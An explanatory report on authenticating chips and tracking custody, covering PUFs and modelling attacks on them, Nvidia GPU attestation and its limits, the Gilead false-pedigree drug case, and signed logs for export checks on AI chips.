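Engineers call a PUF "strong" if it has a huge number of challenges, like the arbiter design, and "weak" if it has few, like the SRAM design. The terms don't describe how secure the PUF is. SRAM PUFs are the most commonly available type, according to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function* (2025).

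### Recognising a noisy response

The maker must first enrol each chip by measuring its responses in the factory and storing them. Later readings won't match exactly, because temperature, supply voltage and age all affect the circuit. Designers therefore measure uniqueness, which is how much the responses of different chips differ, and reliability, which is how closely one chip repeats its own responses. *Arbiter PUF* (2025) defines both by counting differing bits.

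Suppose each chip gives a 128-bit response, and the checker accepts up to 32 differing bits. An unrelated chip matches each bit with a probability of one half, so it differs in about 64 bits on average. The probability that it differs in 32 or fewer is

P = Σ C(128, *i*) / 2^128, summed over *i* from 0 to 32,

where C(128, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 128 bits. This comes to about one in 156 million, which is below 2^−24, or one in 17 million. If noise flips 5% of a genuine chip's bits, it differs in about 6, and the chance that it exceeds the limit is less than one in a trillion.

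These figures assume that bits are independent and that 0 and 1 are equally likely. If a manufacturing quirk makes 70% of the cells start as 1 on every chip, two unrelated chips differ in only 42% of their bits, or about 54, and the wrong chip passes about once in 22,000 tries. If noise rises so that 20% of the bits flip, a genuine chip differs in about 26 and fails about 7% of the time.

Designers can reduce the noise by using only the steadiest cells. One method in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) is to write a 1 into every cell, switch the power off briefly, and select the cells that come back as 0. These cells are so strongly biased towards 0 that they lose the 1 quickly. The paper also notes that a device can't normally read start-up values while it is running, so most SRAM PUFs can produce a response only after a restart.

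### Turning noisy bits into a key

An SRAM response is a fixed string, so if the chip sends it to the checker, an eavesdropper can copy it. The usual solution is to keep the response inside the chip and derive a secret key from it. The key must be identical every time, but even one wrong bit in the response would change the key completely. The chip therefore stores helper data, which need not be secret, to correct these errors.

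In a simple scheme, the maker picks a random key bit, say 1, and repeats it five times: 11111. Suppose five memory cells start up as 10110. The maker compares the two strings, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 01001, as helper data. The next time the chip starts, noise flips one cell, so the cells read 10010. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the right key bit.

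Someone who reads the helper data learns only that the cells were either 10110 or 01001. This reveals nothing about the key bit if each cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But 10110 is more likely if most cells start as 1, and the reader can then guess the key bit with better than even odds.

With 5% noise, three or more of the five cells flip about 0.12% of the time. A 128-bit key has 128 such groups, so at least one fails in about one start in seven. Using 15 cells for each bit reduces this to about one start in 43,000 but requires 1,920 cells. More sophisticated error-correcting codes need fewer cells. The chip can then use the recovered bits as a shared key or to generate a private key, and nothing secret remains in its memory when the power is off.

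### Predicting an arbiter's answers

The arbiter design's enormous number of responses depends on only 64 unknown quantities. Each is the lead, positive or negative, that one stage gives one signal over the other. In the standard model, the challenge determines only whether each lead is added or subtracted, and the response depends on whether the total is above or below zero. Anyone who can estimate the 64 leads can predict the response to almost any challenge.

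*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. If the totals for the sign patterns +++, ++− and +−+ are all positive, the first stage probably has a large positive lead, so the total for +−− is also positive about seven times in ten.

Machine learning predicts a chip's responses much better with more data. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues collected 200,000 responses from each of 20 arbiter circuits, ten on programmable chips and ten on custom-made ones. Their software models could predict about 99% of the responses. Small changes in supply voltage altered 3% to 5% of the chips' own responses, so a checker that tolerates this much variation would also accept the models' predictions.

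Becker attacked a commercial radio tag marketed for protecting medicines and luxury goods. Becker modelled all ten tags tested from 1,024 response bits, which took 172 milliseconds to collect. The models predicted 85.8% of the responses correctly, nearly matching the tags' own reliability of 87.5%. Becker then put a model on a programmable card that cost less than $25, and the supplier's test software accepted it as a genuine tag.

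These tags also had the weakness of a shared key. Each tag stored an encrypted description of its arbiter circuit so that shops could check the tag offline. A checker with the decryption key could calculate the right answers and so make a clone without machine learning.

### The designers' replies

One response was to make the circuit more complicated. An XOR PUF sends a challenge to several arbiter circuits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them give 1. Rührmair and colleagues failed to model a version with six circuits from the chip data they had, and suggested that one with eight circuits and 512-bit challenges would be too hard to model. Becker then found an attack that needed only about twice as many responses for twice as many circuits. In simulations with 32 circuits, two million responses were enough to predict 84% of the PUF's responses, although the simulated PUF was so noisy that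 it repeated its own responses only 64% of the time. Neural networks have since predicted 96% to 99% of the responses of large XOR PUFs, according to *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions*.

Other designs have also been broken. Fei and colleagues list one from 2018 that was broken in 2020 and another from 2020 that was broken in 2024. They note that PUFs often pass the standard randomness tests but turn out to be easy to model. They instead simulate more than a million circuits, group those that give the same answers to a set of known challenges, and measure how often the circuits in each group agree on new ones. This can show that a design is predictable even if nobody has yet invented a successful attack, but it requires an accurate mathematical model of the circuit.

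Designers can also restrict what an attacker sees. Becker's attack on XOR PUFs needed repeated answers to the same challenge, so one defence is for the tag and the checker to choose each challenge together. But the checker then generally needs a software model of the PUF, which is in effect a shared key. Another defence is to hash the responses inside the chip before sending them. This requires error correction, and Becker reports that an attacker can use the helper data that error correction relies on.

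The more convincing reply is to use a PUF only to produce a key for ordinary cryptography, which means giving up on cheap tags that send raw responses. Rührmair and colleagues say that their attacks don't affect most weak PUFs, including SRAM PUFs, because the responses normally stay inside the chip. The chip manufacturers NXP and Microsemi were already using PUFs to store keys in some products when Becker wrote.

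Keeping a PUF's responses inside the chip doesn't protect against someone who opens the chip. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical clone of an SRAM PUF by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument for editing circuits. The clone's response was identical to the original's. Its memory still worked normally, according to slides by Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), *Invasive PUF Analysis*.

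The target was the researchers' own proof-of-concept chip, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to clone a well-protected commercial one. It does show that whether a chip is "unclonable" depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. Cloning wouldn't be worth the expense for a box of pills, but it might be for a smuggler with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers. An attacker who reads the derived key directly doesn't need a physical clone, since any programmable chip can use the key.

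### Moving a genuine tag

Even a tag that nobody could copy or predict would give the correct response to every challenge after a counterfeiter moved it to a fake. The way the tag is attached has to bind it to the genuine item.

Tags on packaging are the easiest to move, as allegedly happened with the serial-number stickers in the Supermicro case. The maker can use a label that tears or an antenna that breaks when peeled off. This makes a swap harder, but a counterfeiter can still refill a genuine medicine pack or replace the GPUs inside a server.

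A small tag embedded in a chip's package, the hard casing around the silicon, is harder to remove intact. To use it on a fake, a counterfeiter would have to cut it out and build it into another package, or open the genuine package and replace the silicon without damaging the tag. The tag also exposes a remarked chip, one whose printed part number has been changed, because it links to a record of the true number. But it still identifies the package, not the circuit inside.

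A PUF in the chip's own silicon has no separate tag that someone could move to another chip. It may not need extra hardware, since many chips already contain SRAM that can serve as the PUF. Koeberl and colleagues proposed using SRAM PUFs to detect counterfeit chips, but based their design on a theoretical model. *Evaluation of a PUF Device Authentication Scheme on a Discrete 0.13um SRAM* tested the scheme with measurements from a real memory chip.

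A recycled chip sold as new would pass all these tests, because it is the chip in the maker's record. But its start-up values may hint at its age. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi review attempts to distinguish new chips from aged ones by applying machine learning to these values.

An item's surface can also serve as a fingerprint. Paper has a random pattern of fibres, and plastic and metal have a fine grain. The maker photographs a small area at the factory, and an inspector later photographs the same spot to compare. As with the 128-bit response, the comparison has to allow for some differences, here from scratches, dirt and lighting. Nothing has to be added to the product, unlike with the random printed patches that EUIPO describes. The method also works on a server that is switched off or broken, where a PUF in a chip would not.

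Remarkers who sand the old markings off a chip would destroy its surface fingerprint, so the chip would fail the check. But the fingerprint covers only the photographed surface, so a server's case still matches after the GPUs inside are replaced. The inspector also has to take the photograph in person, because an owner who kept a good photograph of the original could send it again after the server has gone.

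For export controls on AI chips, the best place for the identifier is the GPU's own silicon, because smugglers want the GPU. But that identifier covers only the GPU, not the rest of the machine. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi point out that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if someone has modified or replaced another part. For example, a server with eight genuine GPUs could have a substituted network card or altered firmware, and all eight GPUs would still pass an identity check.

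## Device keys and signed reports from AI chips

Nvidia puts a secret key into the silicon of its data-centre GPUs, and each GPU can use its key to sign a report about itself. Nvidia developed this process, called attestation, for confidential computing, which lets customers run software on a rented machine without its owner being able to read or alter their data. Before sending anything private, a customer can use the report to check that the machine has a genuine GPU with unmodified firmware. An export inspector could ask for the same report.

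Nvidia publishes only outlines of how the system works internally. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest by intercepting the messages between an H100 and its software.

### From the factory to the verdict

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a different private key, called the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key later. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it, according to Gu and colleagues. Even a driver modified by a dishonest owner has no access to the key.

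The checker's software first collects a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the "provisioner" that certifies individual chips, this particular GPU, and the key that will sign the report. The last two come from the GPU and the other three from the driver. A modified driver could supply a false root, so the checker replaces the root with its own trusted copy before verifying the signatures.

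The GPU doesn't sign the report with the Device Identity Key itself. It derives a second key, the attestation key, from the secret in its fuses and the hashes of certain firmware, roughly

attestation key = *f*(secret in the fuses, hash of the firmware).

The key changes if the firmware changes, so altered firmware couldn't sign with the genuine version's key even if it got past the GPU's start-up checks.

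The checker also sends a fresh random value. Intel's Trust Authority service, which verifies Nvidia GPUs together with the server's main processor, uses a 32-byte value, compared with 8 bytes for a passport (Intel, 2026).

The GPU returns a signed report containing the random value and 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The checker downloads Nvidia's reference files for those versions, verifies their signatures, and compares their hashes with those in the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

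Because the checker fetches the reference files for whichever versions the report names, an outdated version with known security holes could still match its reference file. The result includes the version numbers, so a checker can require a minimum version.

A certificate can also become untrustworthy after Nvidia issues it, for example if someone steals the key. The checker therefore queries an online Nvidia service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. In practice, the software does this before it requests the report.

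The verdict is a list of results, which Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines one by one. Intel has published a sample for two Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. The main entries for the first GPU are:

| Entry | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | The type of chip |
| Device ID | A 48-digit number | Which individual GPU signed |
| Random value matches | True | The report answers this challenge |
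| Measurements | Success | The hashes match the reference values |
| Secure boot | True | The GPU checks firmware signatures at start-up |
| Debugging | Disabled | The GPU's debugging facilities are off |
| Certificate status | Valid | Nvidia has not revoked the certificate |

### DICE, SPDM and the Trusted Platform Module

The central idea of DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a specification from the industry group Trusted Computing Group, is to derive a key from a device secret and a firmware hash. Each layer of firmware gets its own key and certificate, and the certificate contains a hash of the firmware it covers. In Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor, for example, one certificate holds a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and the next holds a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based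 Reference Measurement Sharing*.

SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, is a standard set of messages for requesting a component's certificates and signed measurements. It works for GPUs, switches and network cards, so a checker doesn't need a separate method for each. The checker can therefore look for a substituted network card, which an identity check on the GPUs alone would miss.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, usually on a computer's main board, that has its own key. As the computer starts, the TPM stores hashes of the software that loads, and it can later sign them in a statement called a quote.

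Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch tray that uses both SPDM and a TPM. The tray links the GPUs in one of Nvidia's large GB200 systems. A checker can use SPDM to get measurements of the firmware in the switch chips, the management controller and other parts. The TPM covers the software that starts the operating system. The checker needs a network connection to the tray and a login.

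One of the tray's commands lets the checker leave out the random value, in which case the management controller generates one. This is convenient for an owner checking the tray for faults, but a remote inspector should always supply the value, because otherwise the owner could send an old report.

### What a passing result shows

A GPU passes only if a device holding an Nvidia-certified key signed this report in answer to this challenge, and the firmware it measured matches Nvidia's reference values. Passing is strong evidence of the GPU's origin, and fairly strong evidence that nobody has altered its firmware. It also establishes the GPU's identity if the checker has a record of the device ID to compare it with.

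The result contains nothing about custody, as Nvidia's list has no entry for the owner, location or any earlier holder. The person on Nvidia's forum who wondered whether two H100 cards were counterfeit or refurbished could largely rule out a counterfeit by attesting them. But a refurbished H100 would also pass, because it has the same key as when it was new and can run the same firmware.

Attestation can help with overproduction, because surplus chips would fail it if nobody had certified their keys, even if they were otherwise identical to the authorised chips. This works only if the factory can't obtain extra certificates.

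The measurements cover only firmware and settings, so they cannot show whether the circuits follow the intended design. If someone secretly changed the design before production, every chip made from it could still receive a valid certificate, run the right firmware and pass the check.

They don't cover all the software either. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, someone loaded a modified Nvidia driver and was surprised that the GPU still passed. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor. A customer with private data needs a separate report from that processor to check whether the driver is genuine.

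For an inspector who only wants to identify the GPU, a modified driver is less of a problem with signed reports than with serial numbers. The driver can withhold the GPU's report but can't change it without invalidating the signature. However, it could send the inspector's challenge to a GPU somewhere else.

### Testing the servers in the warehouse

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have passed this test, since a non-working replica can't sign anything, whatever its label. Cheap working computers that displayed the right serial numbers would also have failed, because the private keys were inside the real GPUs, which were allegedly in China.

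The inspector would have needed the servers to be running. Nvidia's own eight-GPU H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so it would be hard to test many of them in a warehouse full of boxed machines. But, as with the registry, a random sample of 30 would probably expose an owner who had sold a tenth of the servers. Attesting the 240 GPUs in that sample would take 30 requests, since Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request.

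The inspector also needs the owner to cooperate, or at least to provide administrator access. Some versions of Intel's software require the GPUs to be in confidential-computing mode. An H100 enters that mode only after a reset, as Gu and colleagues note, and the reset would interrupt any work in progress.

The next step is to connect to Nvidia for the reference files and the revocation check. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes separate online services for these two jobs and a third that can do the whole verification. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a system Nvidia offers for sites without internet access, which keeps local copies of the reference and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use this system.

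The connection should run through the inspector's own equipment, because a server with internet access could be used to cheat. The smuggler could replace the dummies with cheap computers that forward each challenge to the real GPUs in China and return the answers. The signatures would be valid and the device IDs correct. Intel's instructions require the driver supplying the evidence to run on the same server as the GPU, but the smuggler would be running different software. The inspector would have to disconnect the machine from every outside network and look for hidden radio links, and should preferably start it with trusted software.

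Finally, the inspector has to match the device IDs to the export record. If the record lists only the serial number on each server's case, a pass shows that the GPUs in the room are genuine but not that they are the exported ones, since the owner could have borrowed GPUs of the same model for the day. Nvidia or the server maker would need to give the inspector a list of the device IDs that left the factory in each server. Recording the IDs would also expose an owner who moved the same eight GPUs from one server to the next during the inspection.

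### Which chips Nvidia's fleet tool can attest

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence service can do some of this without a visit. The owner installs a small program on each server to send data about its GPUs to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's announcement, the service also collects signed measurements and has them verified every day or on demand. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPU, but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

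This leaves out the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips in the Hsu smuggling case. The fleet tool can still report inventory, temperature and faults for a Hopper GPU, but it doesn't provide a signed identity. An owner who tampers with the server's software may be able to send false data.

Hopper GPUs have device keys and Intel's service attests them, so the hardware isn't the obstacle. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the single-GPU procedure as identical for Hopper and Blackwell. The difference may be the operating mode. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the fleet tool's attestation applies to systems that are *not* in confidential-computing mode. Owners who don't need that protection would normally run their servers without it. A regulator could probably get signed reports from Hopper chips, but the owners might have to change how they run their servers.

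Chips older than Hopper are harder still. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper, and Intel lists no earlier generation as supported.

In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia plans to require cloud firms outside the US to use it. The total isn't broken down by generation, and if any of these GPUs are Hopper chips, the tool can attest fewer than the total.

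People who rent GPUs often have no access to attestation. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, propose a substitute that any renter can run. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different regions of its memory. The renter can use the pattern of delays as a fingerprint and compare it with later readings to see whether the provider has swapped the GPU. The method needs no key from Nvidia, so it might be useful for older chips. But a pattern of delays isn't secret like a private key, and a provider who could tamper with the program might be able to replay an old reading.

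### Trust in the maker

A checker who relies on attestation has to trust Nvidia for several things. Nvidia certifies the device keys, supplies the reference values and runs the revocation service. It acknowledges that it holds the first two roles in its documentation for network devices. A checker can use independent software for the comparison, but the reference values still come from Nvidia. Even Intel's option for verifying GPUs locally gets its reference files and revocation data from Nvidia.

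Evidence signed by Nvidia is acceptable for checking whether a dealer has sold a fake Nvidia chip. It is less satisfactory for a government that suspects Nvidia itself of hiding something in the chip.

Nvidia also has to keep its own signing keys safe, and they aren't all in one place. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes a root authority for switch trays, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and further authorities at each manufacturing facility that certify the individual devices. A thief could certify fakes with just one factory's signing key. Nvidia could revoke the factory's certificate, but then the genuine devices certified with that key would also fail verification until Nvidia gave them new certificates.

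A stolen key compromises only the device it came from, but a clone with that key passes every check until Nvidia learns of the theft and revokes the certificate. Waiting for the certificate to expire won't help, because the GPU certificates in Intel's sample are valid until the end of the year 9999.

Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of device certificates, so Nvidia can presumably revoke them individually. It could revoke the certificates of GPUs that it knows were smuggled into China. Those GPUs would then fail attestation, but they would still compute as before, and their new owners might never need to attest them. Checks against a local copy of the revocation data may also miss certificates revoked since the copy was last updated.

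### Physical attacks on server processors

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack on the security features of server processors. They report that they recovered attestation keys from Intel processors that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and could use these keys to sign false reports that passed verification. They also report extracting signing keys from protected software on a recent AMD processor. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with around $170,000 estimated in earlier work.

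The attack also affects GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. A GPU's report identifies the GPU but not the computer it is in, so customers using confidential computing rely on the main processor's report for that. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications with no protection while the Nvidia check still passed.

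Intel (2025) had already responded that year to two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected an older generation of its processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the part of its current processors that would need fixing.

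The chip makers' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect. But in an export inspection, the party suspected of cheating owns the building and can spend months alone with the hardware. Some services responded to TEE.fail by checking that their machines are in a secure data centre. An export inspector can't assume a secure location, because the inspection is supposed to establish where the hardware is.

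Nvidia likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU, such as opening the package to probe the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. A smuggler would have little reason to try them. Each key identifies only one GPU, so hiding the absence of 1,000 GPUs would mean extracting about 1,000 keys, and a GPU destroyed in the process can't be sold. Forwarding the inspector's challenges to the real GPUs would be much cheaper and leave them intact.

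## Records of who has held an item

A GPU can sign a report about its firmware, but it doesn't record who has owned it. A custody history has to come from the people and companies that held the item, and some of them may give false information.

### Shared events

GS1's *EPCIS Standard* (2022) defines a common format for companies to share what has happened to their goods. The basic unit is an event, which records one completed step in a business process, such as packing or shipping. When a distributor receives a server, for example, the event would contain the server's identifier, the time, the place and the reason for the scan. In the 2022 version, events can also include sensor readings, such as the temperature of a shipment. This version is also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *EPC Information Services (EPCIS)* (2024).

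According to GS1's slides about vaccines (2022), a company can learn from these events where the vaccines shipped on 8 June are now, which path a shipment took, and which parties had contact with the products on the way.

Some events link one item to another. If a warehouse records that it packed a server onto a pallet, later scans of the pallet also count as sightings of the server. This saves a lot of scanning, but if someone takes the server off the pallet without recording it, the server's history will continue to show it wherever the pallet is scanned.

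The standard covers how companies share events but lets them decide how to obtain the data. An event doesn't have to come from a scan. GS1 gives the example of software that creates an event when a product passes its expiry date. Similarly, a clerk could record a "received" event without opening the lorry. A company can also declare that one of its earlier events was a mistake, so anyone relying on an event should check whether the company has withdrawn it.

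### Invented histories for HIV medicines

Companies can also pass the history along with the goods. In 2021, US law required every sale of a prescription drug to come with a record of all earlier sales, back to the manufacturer. The drug trade calls this record a pedigree, but it doesn't have to be checked, as a pedigree in NIST's sense does.

In 2021 Gilead Sciences, which makes several HIV medicines, sued a large group of wholesalers, pharmacies and individuals in New York over bottles with false pedigrees. Gilead (2022) says many of the bottles came from suppliers who had bought the medicine back from patients, often people who were homeless or had drug problems. Most of the packaging was genuine, though some bottles had fake caps or sticky patches where the patient's label had been. A few contained the wrong drug, which in the bottles Gilead tested was most often quetiapine, an antipsychotic.

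Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) describes how the company recognised the false pedigrees. Many listed a first sale from Gilead to a firm that was not one of its 16 authorised US distributors for HIV medicines. Any pharmacy could have spotted this, because Gilead lists the distributors on its website. Other pedigrees named an authorised distributor as the first buyer. Gilead had to check its own sales records to find that it had never sold those lots to the named distributor.

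Other warning signs were visible without Gilead's records. Some pedigrees showed the same drug arriving in several states on the same day, or a wholesaler selling it before receiving it. The price was also suspicious, because Gilead charges all its authorised distributors the same list price, yet these bottles were cheaper after supposedly passing through several firms.

Gilead obtained two versions of the pedigree for a bottle sold by Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. In the version that went to the pharmacy, Gilead had sold the bottle directly to Gentek, a supplier that was not an authorised distributor. The version that Safe Chain later sent to Gilead had an extra sale at the start, to an authorised distributor in Puerto Rico. According to the files' metadata, Safe Chain created the first version on the day it sold the bottle and the second six weeks later, three days before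 sending it to Gilead.

The complaint also alleges that Safe Chain paid a licensed wholesaler, Mr. Unlimited, up to $1,500 an order to act as a middleman for an unlicensed supplier, Rapid's Tex. The purchase orders listed this payment as a "PASS THROUGH FEE". Mr. Unlimited's pedigrees still named Rapid's Tex, so Safe Chain allegedly wrote new ones that left it out.

Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Patrick and Charles Boyd, were convicted at a criminal trial in Florida in October 2025. One of the charges was conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. According to *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida, the brothers bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV drugs between April 2020 and September 2021, paying over $92.8 million, or about $3,300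 a bottle. One patient took an antipsychotic by mistake and was unconscious for 24 hours.

In March 2026 the court sentenced Patrick Boyd to 18 years in prison and Charles Boyd to 20. It also ordered the forfeiture of $21.85 million. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* lists the case as under appeal.

By Gilead's count, the wholesalers in its lawsuit together sold 85,247 bottles with false documents over two years. Gilead settled with Safe Chain in 2024. In November 2026 the New York court awarded Gilead $69 million from eight individuals and 18 shell companies that had not defended themselves (Brachmann, 2026). The trade may be continuing, since Gilead (2026) alleges in a new lawsuit that pharmacies are buying black-market bottles through online platforms.

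One of the wholesalers, Scripts, argued in court that a false pedigree doesn't make a bottle counterfeit if the medicine inside is genuine. Donnelly (2023), in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, rejected this at a preliminary stage, though a trial could still have come out differently. The judge found that pedigrees help a manufacturer track and recall its products, and that a false one could make a bottle materially different from what Gilead sells. On this view, the custody history is part of what the buyer pays for, even if the medicine is genuine.

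### Signing each hand-off

Safe Chain's pedigrees were PDF files, so someone could add a sale by Gilead just by typing it in. Digital signatures would have made this much harder. In a signed hand-off, each holder signs the previous record together with the next holder's public key. Bitcoin's original 2008 design transfers coins the same way.

Suppose a maker sells server 4711 to a distributor, who sells it to a buyer. The chain has two records:

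| Record | Content | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server 4711; the distributor's public key; 3 March | The maker |
| 2 | The hash of record 1 and its signature; the buyer's public key; 20 March | The distributor |

The buyer takes the maker's public key from a certificate and uses it to check the signature on record 1. That record contains the distributor's public key, which the buyer uses to check the signature on record 2. The buyer also computes the hash of record 1 and compares it with the hash in record 2. To sell the server later, the buyer signs a third record containing the hash of record 2 and the next holder's public key.

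The distributor can't change record 1, because the maker's signature would no longer match. It also can't hide its own part in the chain, because the maker named it as the next holder. In the Gilead case, Safe Chain would have needed Gilead's private key to add a sale to the distributor in Puerto Rico, or to erase Rapid's Tex and claim that Gilead had sold directly to Mr. Unlimited.

If a supplier bought a bottle back from a patient, the bottle's signed chain would have ended at the pharmacy that dispensed it. The supplier could have extended the chain only with help from someone who had that pharmacy's key.

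The receiver should sign too, because otherwise a dishonest distributor could name a respectable hospital as the next holder of goods that the hospital never ordered. The certificates for the holders' keys also need scrutiny. A certificate may give a company's registered name without revealing who controls it, so a shell company could have a valid key. Gilead alleges that its suppliers were shell companies that shut down when they attracted attention and that new ones took their place.

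Signatures alone also don't stop the distributor from selling the same server twice. It can sign one record for the buyer and another for somebody else, and each chain will look complete to the person who receives it. Someone has to see both chains to notice the conflict.

### Putting the records in a public log

A transparency log is a public list, usually structured as a hash tree, that allows new records to be added and makes later changes to existing records detectable. Web browsers rely on these logs to catch certificates wrongly issued for a website.

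In a log with eight entries, for example, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new values. Hashing those in pairs gives two, and hashing the last two together gives a single value called the root. Changing any entry would change its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator doesn't need to send the other seven entries. It sends h4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3 and then computes

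hash of 3 and 4 = H(h3, h4)

hash of 1 to 4 = H(hash of 1 and 2, hash of 3 and 4)

root = H(hash of 1 to 4, hash of 5 to 8).

If the result matches the root that the operator has published and signed, entry 3 is in the log. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries and one more each time the log doubles in size, so a log of about a million entries needs about 20 hashes. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes.

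Anyone who kept last month's root can ask for a similar proof that the current tree still begins with all of last month's entries, so the operator can't rewrite an old record undetected. But the operator could maintain two different trees and show one to the buyer and the other to customs. Each tree would pass every test on its own, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

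A proof that a record is in the log also doesn't prove that no later record exists for the same item. The buyer of server 4711 wants to know whether the distributor has already signed it over to someone else. To find out, the buyer must either read the whole log or rely on a second tree, sorted by item number, that lets the operator prove which entry for 4711 is the latest.

A blockchain is a log without a single operator. Many computers keep copies and follow a common rule for deciding which batch of records comes next, and each batch contains the hash of the one before. A blockchain is useful when the participants can't agree on who should run the log. For medicines or AI chips, the maker or a regulator could run an ordinary log while outsiders compare the roots, which gives most of the same protection against rewriting with a much simpler system.

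Neither kind of log checks whether a record was true when somebody wrote it. If Safe Chain had put its invented pedigrees on a blockchain, the invented sales would have stayed there permanently, with valid hashes. GS1, which promoted event data as a tool against counterfeiting in its 2013 white paper, conceded that no single method can guarantee the authenticity of physical objects.

A log would still have helped Gilead detect the change to the Gentek pedigree. If Safe Chain had been required to log each pedigree on the day of sale, the second version would have conflicted with the first. Gilead discovered the change only because a pharmacy had kept its copy. The dates in the files were useful evidence, but a more careful forger could have altered them.

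### Lists of components signed by the maker

A buyer may care less about who held a server than about whether any holder replaced its parts. A platform certificate addresses this with a list, signed by the computer maker, of the components in one particular machine, usually with each part's maker, model and serial number. The certificate also identifies the machine's Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with its own key.

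NIST's guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) demonstrates the method with laptops and servers from several manufacturers, including Dell, HP and Intel. When a machine arrives, the buyer's software first confirms that its security chip is the one named in the certificate by checking that it holds that chip's key. The software then compares the installed components with the signed list. If someone has replaced the network card along the way, the serial numbers won't match. The owner repeats the comparison while the machine is in use, since someone could also swap a part later.

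Some changes are legitimate. For example, a reseller may add memory at the customer's request and can then sign a supplementary certificate that lists only the changes. The buyer has to decide whether to trust the reseller as well as the maker.

A replacement card would pass the check if it reported the original's serial number. But faking the number takes much more work than installing a cheaper card, so the check should catch most commercial fraud. Catching a determined attacker requires parts that can answer a challenge with their own keys, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can.

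The certificate also begins with the maker's signature, so the maker may have unknowingly listed a counterfeit chip that was already on the circuit board when the board reached the computer factory. NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability*, first published as a draft in 2024, addresses these earlier stages by proposing that manufacturers store their records in repositories for their own industries, with cryptographic links from each record to the ones before it. An equipment buyer could then follow the links back through the board maker to the chip factory, but would still be relying on each company's word about its own step.

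### What happens when holders cheat

The strongest practical design combines these measures. The server contains a chip with its own private key. At each hand-off, the receiver challenges the chip in person, both parties sign a record that includes the chip's answer, and the record goes into a public log.

The log can also help date the chip's answer. If the receiver includes the log's latest root in the challenge, the chip must have answered after the operator published that root, because nobody could have known the value earlier. The chip must also have answered before the record entered the log. If the root was published at 10:00 and the record was added at 11:00, the chip answered during that hour.

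Suppose first that everyone signs but some receivers skip the challenge. The server goes from the maker to a distributor, then to a reseller and finally to a data centre, which is the first to test it. If the test fails, someone replaced the server after it left the maker. The distributor and the reseller both signed for "server 4711", but their signatures only prove that they accepted something under that name. Either of them, or a lorry driver, could have made the swap. If the reseller had tested the chip on arrival and it had passed, the distributor would be ruled out.

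If the data centre's test succeeds, the missing checks matter less because the genuine chip has arrived. But the account of who held it on the way depends entirely on the word of the distributor and the reseller.

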